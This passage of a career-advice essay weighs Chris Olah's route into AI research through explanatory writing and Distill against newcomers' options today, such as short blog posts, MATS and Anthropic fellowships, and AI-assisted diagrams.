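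The Distill template is still free to use. The editors recommended following the example of David Ha, a researcher who had used it to publish articles with his collaborators, giving each project its own website. Such a site belongs to no single author or employer, so it keeps some of the neutrality Olah had wanted from a journal.

In December 2021, five months after the hiatus began, Olah's new company, Anthropic, opened a website for its interpretability research on language models. It named the site the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, after Circuits, a series of Distill articles on image-recognition networks. The team explains there that it would previously have submitted the work to Distill, and that it took the idea of a separate website from Ha.

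The site is still active. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of its news feed, lists polished articles and short research notes, with entries as late as July 2026. *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) is one of the notes from June. The team asks readers to treat such notes like a few minutes of a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting, and expects never to write papers about some of them. Distill's editors worried in 2018 that their high standards were discouraging people from sharing early results, but they never found a way to publish work this rough.

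The Thread solves Distill's labour problem mainly because Anthropic pays people to do the research. It is less neutral than Distill because one company owns the site, although the team has left room for collaborations with other institutions. In 2017 Olah objected to company blogs because they excluded outside collaborators and often gave individual authors too little prominence.

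## Should a newcomer copy the approach?

In 2021, 80,000 Hours asked Olah what others could learn from his career. He said that he had not been an exceptional artist or exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he had "very plausibly" been the best person in the world at combining the two.

He described this in terms of the Pareto frontier of skills, the set of skill combinations that nobody else beats on every skill. Suppose an expert rates 9 out of 10 for machine learning and 2 for drawing, a designer rates 2 and 9, and Olah rates 7 and 6. All three are on the frontier because none beats another at both skills. But if an explanation is only as good as the weaker skill behind it, Olah's would rate 6 and the others' would rate 2. Olah could work without a team, while the expert and the designer could work together, as people did at Distill. According to Topos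 Institute, each Distill article had a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist behind it.

He thinks people with unusual combinations of skills face less competition, because universities and employers already train large numbers of people in the standard ones. Most combinations are useless, however, so choosing one takes judgement. Being on the frontier, where nobody else is better at every skill in the combination, means little by itself. In a group of 1,000 people whose skills are unrelated, one person is the best at any given skill, but on average about 7 people are on the frontier for two skills and about 29 for three. With enough skills, nearly everyone is on it. Olah's combination was useful because many people were entering a field with confusing ideas and few good pictures.

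Someone who followed his reasoning today might not start a blog. He also suggests managing people as well as doing technical work, a combination he calls "a huge superpower", and combining science with web development. He says scientists who can build interactive tools explore their data in ways that summary statistics don't allow. 80,000 Hours' collection of career tips, *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), included his advice on combining skills four years after he gave it.

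### What employers and training programmes look for

Public work can stand in for a credential only if employers accept it. Law firms could not be as flexible about qualifications as machine-learning institutions, most of which, Olah found, care mainly about results. One university even encouraged him to apply for a professorship.

Anthropic still encourages applicants to show this kind of work. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it tells people who have done interesting independent research, "written a thoughtful blog post" or contributed to open-source software to put that at the top of their CV. About half of its technical staff have PhDs, while plenty of others never went to college. A newcomer can write a thoughtful post without making custom diagrams.

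MATS, a fellowship that trains people in AI safety research under experienced mentors, also recommends publishing blog posts and findings to build a track record and "cultivate strong references".

Such advice doesn't show how much a post affects decisions. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five cohorts, gives a better idea of what affects them. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and around 120 received offers. Language models graded applicants in the first two stages, and about 600 advanced to the research streams, which ranked them. A good post might count as evidence of research skill in such a process, but its polish probably matters much less.

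An applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts. References from people at AI safety organisations carried more weight in selection than other references. A tutorial might therefore help most if it leads to a paper, or if someone in the field reads it and gets to know the author.

Even a strong application is an uncertain guide to how well someone will do. In the three cohorts with suitable data, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test predicted who would get in, but not how mentors rated them afterward.

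### The price of a tutorial

Olah doubts that career rewards alone can justify making highly polished explanations. He told 80,000 Hours that even if institutions treated a tutorial like a typical paper, the tutorial would take "five times more effort", and people wouldn't do that for the credit. Those who make these explanations mostly have a strong internal drive to do so. Taken literally, his figure means that an hour spent on papers would still earn five times as much credit as an hour spent on tutorials.

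He gave that figure in conversation and hadn't measured it, and a newcomer may get a better rate. Beginners can't yet produce papers at an experienced researcher's pace, and they have to learn the subject anyway. If they would have spent 120 of the 200 hours behind a post studying regardless, writing the post adds only 80 hours. Writing is also a way for authors to test what they have learned. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter argue that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could.

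The same essay warns more bluntly that the informal support Olah had received was "unreliable" and hard to build a career on. Aspiring explainers had no career path and few role models.

There is now at least some paid work explaining research. In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a *Creative Technologist, Editorial* to turn AI research into "compelling online experiences". That job is on an editorial team, though, so it may not lead to research. For a role on its interpretability team, Anthropic wants people who enjoy writing up their results, "even when they're null", but it also expects everyone on the team to write code and run experiments, so explaining well is not enough to get the job.

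### One long post or ten short ones

Olah's longest posts took about 200 hours each. In that time, a newcomer could write ten 20-hour posts. Suppose a successful post of either length would lead to the same opportunity, such as an invitation to work with a researcher, and that each short post has a small chance, p, of succeeding.

As a rule of thumb, the long post is the better choice only if its chance of success is more than ten times p. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because a second success adds nothing once the door is open. If the short posts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them works is

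1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and the long post has to beat that.

| Chance for each short post | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | How many times likelier the long post must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 9.6 |
| 5% | 40% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 65% | 6.5 |

In practice, the posts' chances of success aren't independent. If a writer misunderstands the subject, all ten posts will probably fail, which lowers the chance that any of them works and strengthens the case for one long post. But a writer of several posts can learn from the response to the third before starting the fourth, while someone who spends 200 hours on one draft gets that feedback only at the end.

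An extremely good explanation can attract a thousand times as many readers as a decent one, so one outstanding post can reach more people than ten adequate ones. Whether that matters depends on the author's goal. Writing the standard reference on a topic requires the outstanding post. But a newcomer who wants a mentor needs only a few of the right readers, and a short post that extends a researcher's paper could reach them.

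Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has no PhD, is the obvious example of the strategy that takes less effort. In the introduction to a 2025 interview, Wiblin says Nanda wrote one blog post a day for a month to get over his perfectionism. Wiblin credits those posts with helping to seed the field and with introducing Nanda to his partner of four years. Nanda had also worked in interpretability for about four years by then, so he must have written the posts when he was new to the field or before he entered it. He later put unedited three-hour videos of himself reading papers on YouTube, and one has had 30,000 views.

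Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was "mostly luck", and that he joined a tiny field just as excitement about it was growing. He said a person can quickly become one of the most experienced people in such a field, for reasons that have little to do with ability. But he thinks people can improve their odds by creating more chances for something good to happen, and he recommends writing publicly as one way to do so, an argument that favours writing many posts over one.

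A newcomer could also put 20 hours to good use by applying to a formal programme. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked applicants to his 2025 MATS stream to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem and then send him a write-up. He accepted people of all backgrounds, and his scholars typically publish a paper at a leading conference as joint first author. Applicants he turns down still have a write-up they can publish.

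### Other people who explained their way in

Jay Alammar is the closest parallel to Olah as an illustrator. His 2018 post *The Illustrated Transformer* became a standard introduction to transformers, as Olah's post had for LSTMs. He later joined Cohere, which builds language models, and helped make a free course about them there. He also co-wrote a textbook on the subject. His explanations seem to have led mainly to more explanatory work, a good outcome for someone who wants that but a different career from Olah's.

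Two people who wrote for Distill did become prominent in research. Gabriel Goh published his article on momentum while at the University of California, Davis. He later moved to OpenAI and co-wrote the 2021 paper on CLIP, a model that connects images with text. David Ha, who co-wrote Distill's early article on handwriting, had worked in finance and posted his neural-network experiments on his own blog before he joined Google Brain. In 2023 he co-founded Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo. Like Olah, both could do original research as well as present it, so one can't tell from their careers what the presentation achieved by itself.

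These people's stories are known because they all succeeded. Career podcasts don't feature people who spent 200 hours on an explanation that nobody read. Without knowing how many such people there are, nobody can estimate the chance of success from the famous cases.

Much career advice has this problem. Holden Karnofsky admits in 80,000 Hours' 2025 collection that his does too. He looks at people doing great things and asks how they got there, "and that's most of it". He suggests treating a choice of skill as a guess and checking early whether it is working, including by asking people who can judge the work, even if they don't share all of one's views. For an explanatory post, links or serious questions from a few strangers would be an encouraging sign, and stronger evidence than praise from friends.

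Olah and Nanda also both entered the field early, and timing is harder to copy. Olah compares research to a market, in which people can either speed up work on popular problems slightly or look for something that others undervalue. Careful illustration of neural networks was undervalued in 2014, but it is probably less so now that so many people know how well it worked for him, which is a reason not to follow him too closely. A newcomer could still look for an area of AI safety where researchers are producing results faster than anyone is explaining them.

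### When a model can draw the diagrams

AI models can now write explanations, draw the pictures and program interactive figures, and experienced explainers already use them. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) thanked his "co-author Gemini 2.5 Pro", a Google model to which he had given a long voice memo and 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of his old blog posts. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he apologised for his slides. He had published the two posts behind the talk at four o'clock the previous morning, so he had largely left the slides to NanoBanana, Google's image generator.

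These are one researcher's habits. They show that AI has made explanations easier to produce, but not how much readers learn from them. In July 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models performed at roughly a junior level in most subjects, well short of experts. Models have improved greatly since then, so a newcomer can't count on explaining a well-known idea better than a model does.

Easier production changes Olah's argument about skills. Suppose AI raises everyone's drawing to 7 out of 10. The expert who rated 9 for machine learning and 2 for drawing now rates 9 and 7, and beats Olah's old 7 and 6 on both. A newcomer who rated 5 and 3 now rates 5 and 7. The newcomer's explanations get better because the weaker skill rises from 3 to 5, but the expert's improve far more because the weaker skill rises from 2 to 7. Understanding of the subject remains scarce.

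Readers can now also learn by questioning a language model. Nanda recommends that learners ask one to set them exercises on a paper and correct their answers, which a fixed tutorial can't do for each reader. Somebody puzzled by one gate in an LSTM can ask about that gate. It is therefore harder now than it was for Olah to write a useful explanation of a familiar method. A post that presents a new experiment, or a better way to think about a recent result, gives readers something they couldn't get by asking a model about older work.

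AI also makes a polished post weaker evidence of its author's ability. *MATS fellow selection* found that applicants whose text a detector flagged as AI-written faced an unstated penalty, and recommended an explicit policy on AI use. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks applicants to write their own first drafts and then use Claude to refine them. Published code and experiments that the author can answer questions about give an employer better evidence of ability than good diagrams do.

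Using AI for production would lower the chance of success a long post needs to break even. If AI did most of that work and cut a 200-hour post to 40 hours, the post would replace only two short ones and would need slightly less than twice the chance of success of each. The author could spend the time saved on understanding the subject or showing drafts to readers.

### University and finishing a large project

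One of the most common questions people email Olah is whether they should go to university. He told 80,000 Hours that nearly everyone who asks should. Working alone takes the self-discipline to keep going without deadlines from anyone else, which many people lack. His test for skipping university is whether someone has already completed a large, self-motivated project and can afford to support themselves. Many of the Thiel Fellows he saw thrive had done such projects, and some had finished a degree before they were 20.

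Olah guesses that self-motivation matters more than talent for this approach, but he doesn't feel qualified to advise people very different from him. Leaving university also had bigger drawbacks than he expected. Almost all US work visas require a degree, so he relied on a visa for people of "extraordinary ability". He also found it much harder to make friends and meet partners.

Olah recommends that people considering a doctorate compare particular research groups, in universities or companies, by how much they would learn there. Nanda gives similar advice in his interview with Wiblin and adds that students needn't finish their PhDs. He persuaded one promising interpretability researcher to leave a PhD several years early and join his team.

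There are also more organised ways to get a mentor than Olah had in 2013. Anthropic runs a fellowship with funding and mentors, though it doesn't currently offer internships, which is how Olah started at Google. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. The selection criteria still favour people with some practical experience. In one 2026 listing, Anthropic included machine-learning research projects and a record of open-source contributions among the things that would make an applicant a particularly good fit.

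Some programmes take people with less. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how someone with no machine-learning experience on their CV won a place in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team. This is another success story, and the programme rejects most applicants. But applying takes far less time than writing a 200-hour post, and people can do both.
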